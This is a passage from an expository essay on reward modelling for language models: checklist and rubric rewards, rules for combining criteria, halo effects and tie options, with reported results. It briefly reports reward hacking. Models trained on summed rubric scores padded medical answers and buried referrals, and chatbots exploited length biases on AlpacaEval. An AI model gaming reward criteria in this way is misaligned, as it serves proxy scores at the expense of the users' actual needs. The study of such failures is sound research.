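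Some features, such as sentiment, are not clearly defined for every response. When a user asked how to fold clothes uniformly, one assistant asked in neutral terms whether they should all be the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites for sentiment, the question was whether they should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read through such cases and use only datasets in which the feature is consistently well defined. They accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

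Rewriting has the same drawback as adding fictitious people to link the short and fat person to everyone else. Both make the conclusion depend on cases that may never occur otherwise.

### Who decides which features are irrelevant

People can have real preferences about length and layout. A reader in a hurry wants a short answer, and a list may be easier to follow than a paragraph. AlpacaEval originally left length and style uncontrolled because its developers found that people had similar biases on their data. They reversed that decision after chatbots exploited these biases to an extent they thought would not have worked on people.

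Regression lets readers choose whether to control for the listed features, because Arena can publish a controlled ranking next to an uncontrolled one. The uncontrolled ranking shows which chatbot's answers people prefer as they are, and the controlled one estimates which they would prefer if those features were equal. A reward model trained on tied pairs gives only one score, which already reflects its developers' decision about which features should not matter.

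Human judgements of counterfactual pairs provide some evidence on the question. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people like structured answers about as much as reward models do, which was a reason not to train the models against structure. The same kind of evidence supported training them against jargon. But three judgements per pair can show only what the majority of a particular group prefers. The people who judged jargon were fluent English speakers in Britain and the United States, recruited through the website Prolific, and the questions were single sentences on general subjects. Doctors reading about a drug might have chosen the technical version.

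### From one context to another

Even a perfect rewrite shows only how much a feature matters in that response to that prompt. Kagan made the same objection in ethics to drawing general conclusions from a matched pair. Averaging over thousands of pairs doesn't solve this, because the average depends on the mix of cases, as it does in conjoint experiments. If a reward model favours conciseness in summaries but penalises it in stories, the average effect of conciseness depends on how many prompts ask for each.

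Reber and colleagues report that their estimates stay stable when the mix of responses changes, but they chose tests in which the effect was not supposed to depend on the mix. They do let the effect differ between responses that have the feature and those that lack it. Removing helpfulness from a helpful answer can change the score by a different amount than adding it to an unhelpful one, and the two estimates differed for several reward models.

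Researchers could look for interactions by rewriting two features at once. A correct, long-winded answer has three relatives: correct and concise, incorrect and long-winded, incorrect and concise. If S is the reward model's score, the interaction is

[S(correct, concise) − S(correct, long-winded)] − [S(incorrect, concise) − S(incorrect, long-winded)].

A value of 0 means conciseness is worth the same in both kinds of answer. The test requires four versions of every response, and each additional feature doubles that number.

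## Judging each feature separately, 2023 to 2026

Developers can also ask judges about each feature separately, such as whether a response is correct and whether it is concise, instead of rewriting responses to isolate a feature. They then have to combine the answers, because the usual training methods need a single reward for each response.

### From error labels to rubrics

People struggle to compare long answers that contain different mixtures of faults. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) therefore proposes that annotators mark the location and type of each fault. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of annotators looked for specific errors in language models' answers and another rated overall quality. The overall ratings under-represented errors of fact and faithfulness, perhaps because people can rate an answer's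 overall quality without checking its facts.

For *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators rated about 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used the same five features on new data. Both used all five features for every prompt.

Since 2025, many researchers have instead used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, often written for a single prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example for a question about treating severe acidosis. It assigns a weight of 5 to recommending a safe dose, 4 to explaining why doctors correct the acidosis only partly, and 2 to interpreting one of the blood values. A language model is usually the judge. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers use rubrics where no exact check exists, and alongside exact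 checks, for instance to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### A checklist for every instruction

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, built such a system for 130,000 instructions taken from real conversations. It works as follows:

1. Four language models of different sizes answer the instruction, so that the answers vary in quality.
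2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads these answers and lists the ways in which an answer could fail. It writes each one as a yes/no question and gives it an importance from 0 to 100.
3. The model to be trained writes two new answers. The larger model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on every question, 25 times over, and the researchers average the scores.
4. If a program can check a requirement exactly, such as whether a word appears, its verdict of 0 or 100 is averaged with the larger model's score.
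5. The answer's total is the average over all questions, weighted by importance.
6. The answer with the higher total becomes the preferred one. The researchers train on the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question.

For the instruction "make a sentence with 'dense'", one question is whether the sentence contains the word (importance 100), and another is whether it is coherent and grammatical (importance 75). A clumsy sentence that contains the word but scores 40 on the second question gets (100 × 100 + 75 × 40)/175, or about 74, across the two. An otherwise perfect sentence without the word gets about 43.

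The researchers also added one general question to every checklist, about whether the answer addresses the request without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone. In early experiments, models had sometimes written an overview of the response instead of the response itself.

To test the method, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the checklist totals and compared it with the same model trained on overall scores. The overall scores came from the same judge, with nearly the same prompt and the same 25 repetitions, but no checklist. They trained a third version using Skywork, a reward model trained on choices between whole responses.

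| Test | Before training | Overall score | Checklist | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

The checklist improved the model on all five tests, while the judge's overall scores made it worse on all five. Programs account for some of the difference, but without them the checklist version still scored 73.8 on FollowBench. The first three tests measure how well a model follows explicit requirements, which is what a checklist contains. Skywork did better on the other two, which compare whole answers to general requests.

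One example suggests why the overall scores were so poor. When the judge rated translations into Spanish, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

### The same ratings, two rankings

Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist so that an answer is acceptable only if it passes every question. But they combine the question scores in a weighted average, so a high score on one question can make up for a low score on another.

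Suppose a judge has checked the eight answers about the Berlin Wall and made no mistakes. Let *c* be 1 if an answer is correct, *k* be 1 if it is concise and *p* be 1 if it is polite, and let each be 0 otherwise. One developer uses a weighted sum,

4*c* + 3*k* + 2*p*.

Another thinks that politeness is worth something only in a correct answer, and uses

4*c* + 3*k* + 2*cp*.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Politeness counts only if correct |
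|---|---|---|
| correct, long-winded, rude | 4 | 4 |
| incorrect, concise, polite | 5 | 3 |
| incorrect, concise, rude | 3 | 3 |

The weighted sum ranks the polite wrong answer above the rude correct one, and the other rule ranks them the opposite way. The three ceteris paribus preferences left this conflict unresolved. The two rules give the same result for 25 of the 28 pairs. Besides the pair above, they differ on two pairs in which both answers are wrong and differ only in politeness, so the sum ranks the polite answer higher and the other rule ties them.

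Both developers have the same ratings of correctness, conciseness and politeness, and all of them are accurate, so the developers could not settle which rule to use by rating more carefully. They would have to ask someone which of the two answers is better as a whole.

Raising the weight of correctness from 4 to 6 would put every correct answer above every wrong one, because conciseness and politeness add up to only 5. But the sum would still reward politeness in wrong answers. Under the other rule, politeness matters only in correct answers. No choice of separate scores can reproduce that rule, because additive scores require the value of each feature to be independent of the others.

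### What a model learns from a weighted sum

With long rubrics, the combination rule can matter a great deal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, using a weighted sum of each rubric's criteria as the reward. It then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a test made of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

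| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but halved appropriateness. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that the response should not bury the referral in verbose text.

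The researchers could see the cause before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Guidelines in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) aim to avoid this problem by telling rubric writers not to write a list of things to mention.

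Grouping criteria changes the incentive even if the criteria stay the same, because a group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold. Suppose six equally weighted criteria form two groups of three. In one group, a model meets the first criterion 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, independently. If the score is a sum over criteria, going from never to always meeting the third raises the expected reward by 1/6, or about 0.17. With grouping, the same change raises it by 1/2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, so meeting the third criterion adds little reward until the model meets the second more often.

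Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the sum. The researchers' full method, ProRubric, recovered 10.8 points. It also rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers attribute the rest of the loss to ProRubric still adding up the groups. But a version with a single group, which leaves nothing to add up, scored 36.9, so there must be another cause too.

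Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues had reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and attributed it to rubrics that fail to mention important faults. Such omissions probably explain part of the reversal in medicine. No criterion in the medical rubrics forbade a needless high-risk test, so recommending one did not lower the summed score. The results also depend on the subject. In writing, training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. Language models, not clinicians, did all the scoring.

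### Other ways to combine the answers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide criteria into essential and additional ones. They calculate a weighted sum, then replace it with 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. If correctness is essential, all four wrong answers about the Berlin Wall get 0. Conciseness and politeness can no longer make up for a mistake, but the reward doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, likewise gives no reward to an agent that fails a mandatory criterion.

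*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares responses on one feature at a time, in a fixed order. When the documents supplied contain the answer to a question, the order is whether the response attempts an answer, then faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness. The preferred response is the one that does better on the first feature where the two differ. Most comparisons ended in a tie, leaving 1,220 of 3,600 to train on.

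Lv, Chen and colleagues propose a more flexible rule in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026). A graph records which criteria depend on others, and a criterion counts for less if the response fails another criterion it depends on. "Politeness counts only if the answer is correct" would be a single link in such a graph, but somebody has to decide on every link.

Even in a plain sum, the weights don't fully determine how much each criterion matters. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a judge's scores for good and bad responses may be wider on one criterion than on another. If correctness scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 and politeness scores from 0.4 to 0.6, correctness has four times the influence at equal weights. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the imbalance but produces many ties.

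Annotators who give one overall judgement may also be following someone else's rule for combining features. The instructions in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) allow "slightly better" only when two responses are equally correct and follow instructions equally well. Under the same instructions, annotators should prefer the shorter response if the two are tied in every other respect. This ceteris paribus preference for brevity belongs to the people who wrote the instructions, and a reward model could learn it from annotators who don't care about length.

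### Whether each rating measures one feature

All these rules assume that a rating for correctness reflects only correctness. In the HelpSteer data, the other ratings correlate with the helpfulness rating, which is the closest to an overall judgement, as follows.

| Rating | 2023 data | 2024 data |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
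| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.94 means that correctness ratings alone account for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. Annotators may have rightly thought that wrong answers don't help anyone, or they may have liked some responses and rated them highly on both. Psychologists call the second possibility the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to work by Edward Thorndike in 1920. If the halo effect is strong, a developer who adds up five ratings is largely counting one overall impression five times, and changing the weight of each rating will make little difference.

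Researchers can look for a halo effect by varying how they ask for ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) compares crowdworkers who rated several criteria together with those who rated them one at a time. Rating them together reduced the variance of the scores, which the researchers consider a likely sign of the effect. People can also misunderstand the criteria, as in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), where evaluators of chatbot answers sometimes confused correctness with depth.

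Language models have similar problems. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reports that the models' scores for different features correlate more strongly than people's do. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), researchers analysed 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o to find how many factors lay behind its five ratings. Correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on one factor, with loadings of about 0.8, although correctness was also linked to a second.

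These correlations could reflect real differences in quality, since a good writer may be both accurate and stylish. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures how far ratings of different traits still correlate after a statistical model removes the effect of each essay's overall quality. This measure averaged 0.26 across 12 language models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. One set of trained human raters had values between 0 and 0.07, but another reached 0.26, so the typical language model was worse at separating the traits than some human raters and about the same as others.

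Many researchers now have the judge assess one criterion at a time, as in the main tests for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). This stops one rating from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole response and can form an impression of it. Clarifying the rubric also has limits. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), it made language models agree more with one another but not with people.

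Agreement also varies from feature to feature. For *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three people rated summaries of product reviews on seven features. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.64 for how many aspects of the product a summary covered, but only 0.34 for how specific it was. Average agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in a second round.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports judgements of research plans both by feature and overall. Language models agreed with the majority of three experts 78–84% of the time on whether a plan addressed its requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on whether it was clear how to carry out the plan. On which plan was better overall, the majority vote of three models matched the experts 69.2% of the time. Judging features separately therefore gives more reliable answers about some features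 but not others.

### When judges can answer "tie" or "cannot judge"

A judge who has to pick a winner cannot report that two responses are equally good or that she finds them incomparable. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that datasets of human preferences seldom let annotators express indifference. Judges who have the option may use it often. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares its new model with an older one on 96 questions asking for opinions and evaluations, and 58 of the results (60.4%) were ties. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 527 report-writing tasks, the new model tied only 15 times (2.85%). Both the opponents and the tasks differed, so the figures don't show that opinions are harder to compare than reports.

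Leaving out ties can make judges look more consistent than they are. *Style Over Substance* (2023) describes an earlier study in which language models and people agreed about 80% of the time after the researchers removed ties and inconsistent answers, but only about 60% when they kept them.

Even with a tie option, some recorded preferences are unstable. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) could say that one response was much better or slightly better than the other, or that the two were about the same. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of cases. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when they tested reward models.

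Other options cover responses too bad to rank. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" when both had egregious faults. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) let annotators answer "Tie" if two responses were equally good and "Both bad / cannot judge" if both were wrong or the pair could not be judged reliably.

None of these options is meant for a judge who understands two acceptable responses but finds them incomparable. She would probably choose "tie", which records her as indifferent. Separate ratings can at least identify the doubtful cases. If two tied responses have the same rating on every feature, indifference is a natural explanation. If one is more correct and the other more polite, the judge may think the advantages balance exactly, or she may have no way of weighing them. Slightly improving one response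 and asking again would help to distinguish these cases, as with the coffee and the tea.

A language model used as the judge can also fail to recognise when stated preferences leave two options unranked. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models stated preferences among 100 items and asked about pairs that these preferences did not rank. In free-form answers, GPT-5.2 reliably recognised that neither item ranked above the other, but a Claude 4.5 model almost never did.

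### What no list contains

Separate ratings are easier to check and reuse than overall choices, which don't record the reason for a preference. A developer who decides that politeness matters less can change its weight from 2 to 1 and rescore every response without asking anyone again. If a response scores unexpectedly high, she can find the criterion responsible and check whether the response meets it.

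But a judge who reads a whole response can notice a fault that is missing from the checklist. Viswanathan and colleagues had to add their general question after models began to write overviews, and the medical rubrics did not mention needless tests. Gunjal and colleagues found it hard to generate useful criteria for mistakes, because this requires predicting which mistakes a model will make. On the safety part of RewardBench, the checklist method picked the better response 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

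Gunjal and colleagues tried a compromise in which the judge reads the whole rubric but gives the response one score from 1 to 10. A model trained on these scores got 35.9% on a set of 1,000 HealthBench questions, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on overall scores given without a rubric. Some of the gain came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics, since a model trained with a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric got 31.7%. HealthBench also uses rubrics for scoring, which may favour models trained with them.

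In their main experiments, the single score also gave better results than adding up the criteria with fixed weights. The medical experiments with Qwen3-4B suggest the same.

The judge can then consider interactions that a sum ignores, and may penalise a fault that the rubric omits. But nobody chooses the combination rule any more or can work it out from the score. To find out whether the judge lets politeness make up for a wrong answer, a developer has to compare its scores for a rude correct answer and a polite wrong one.
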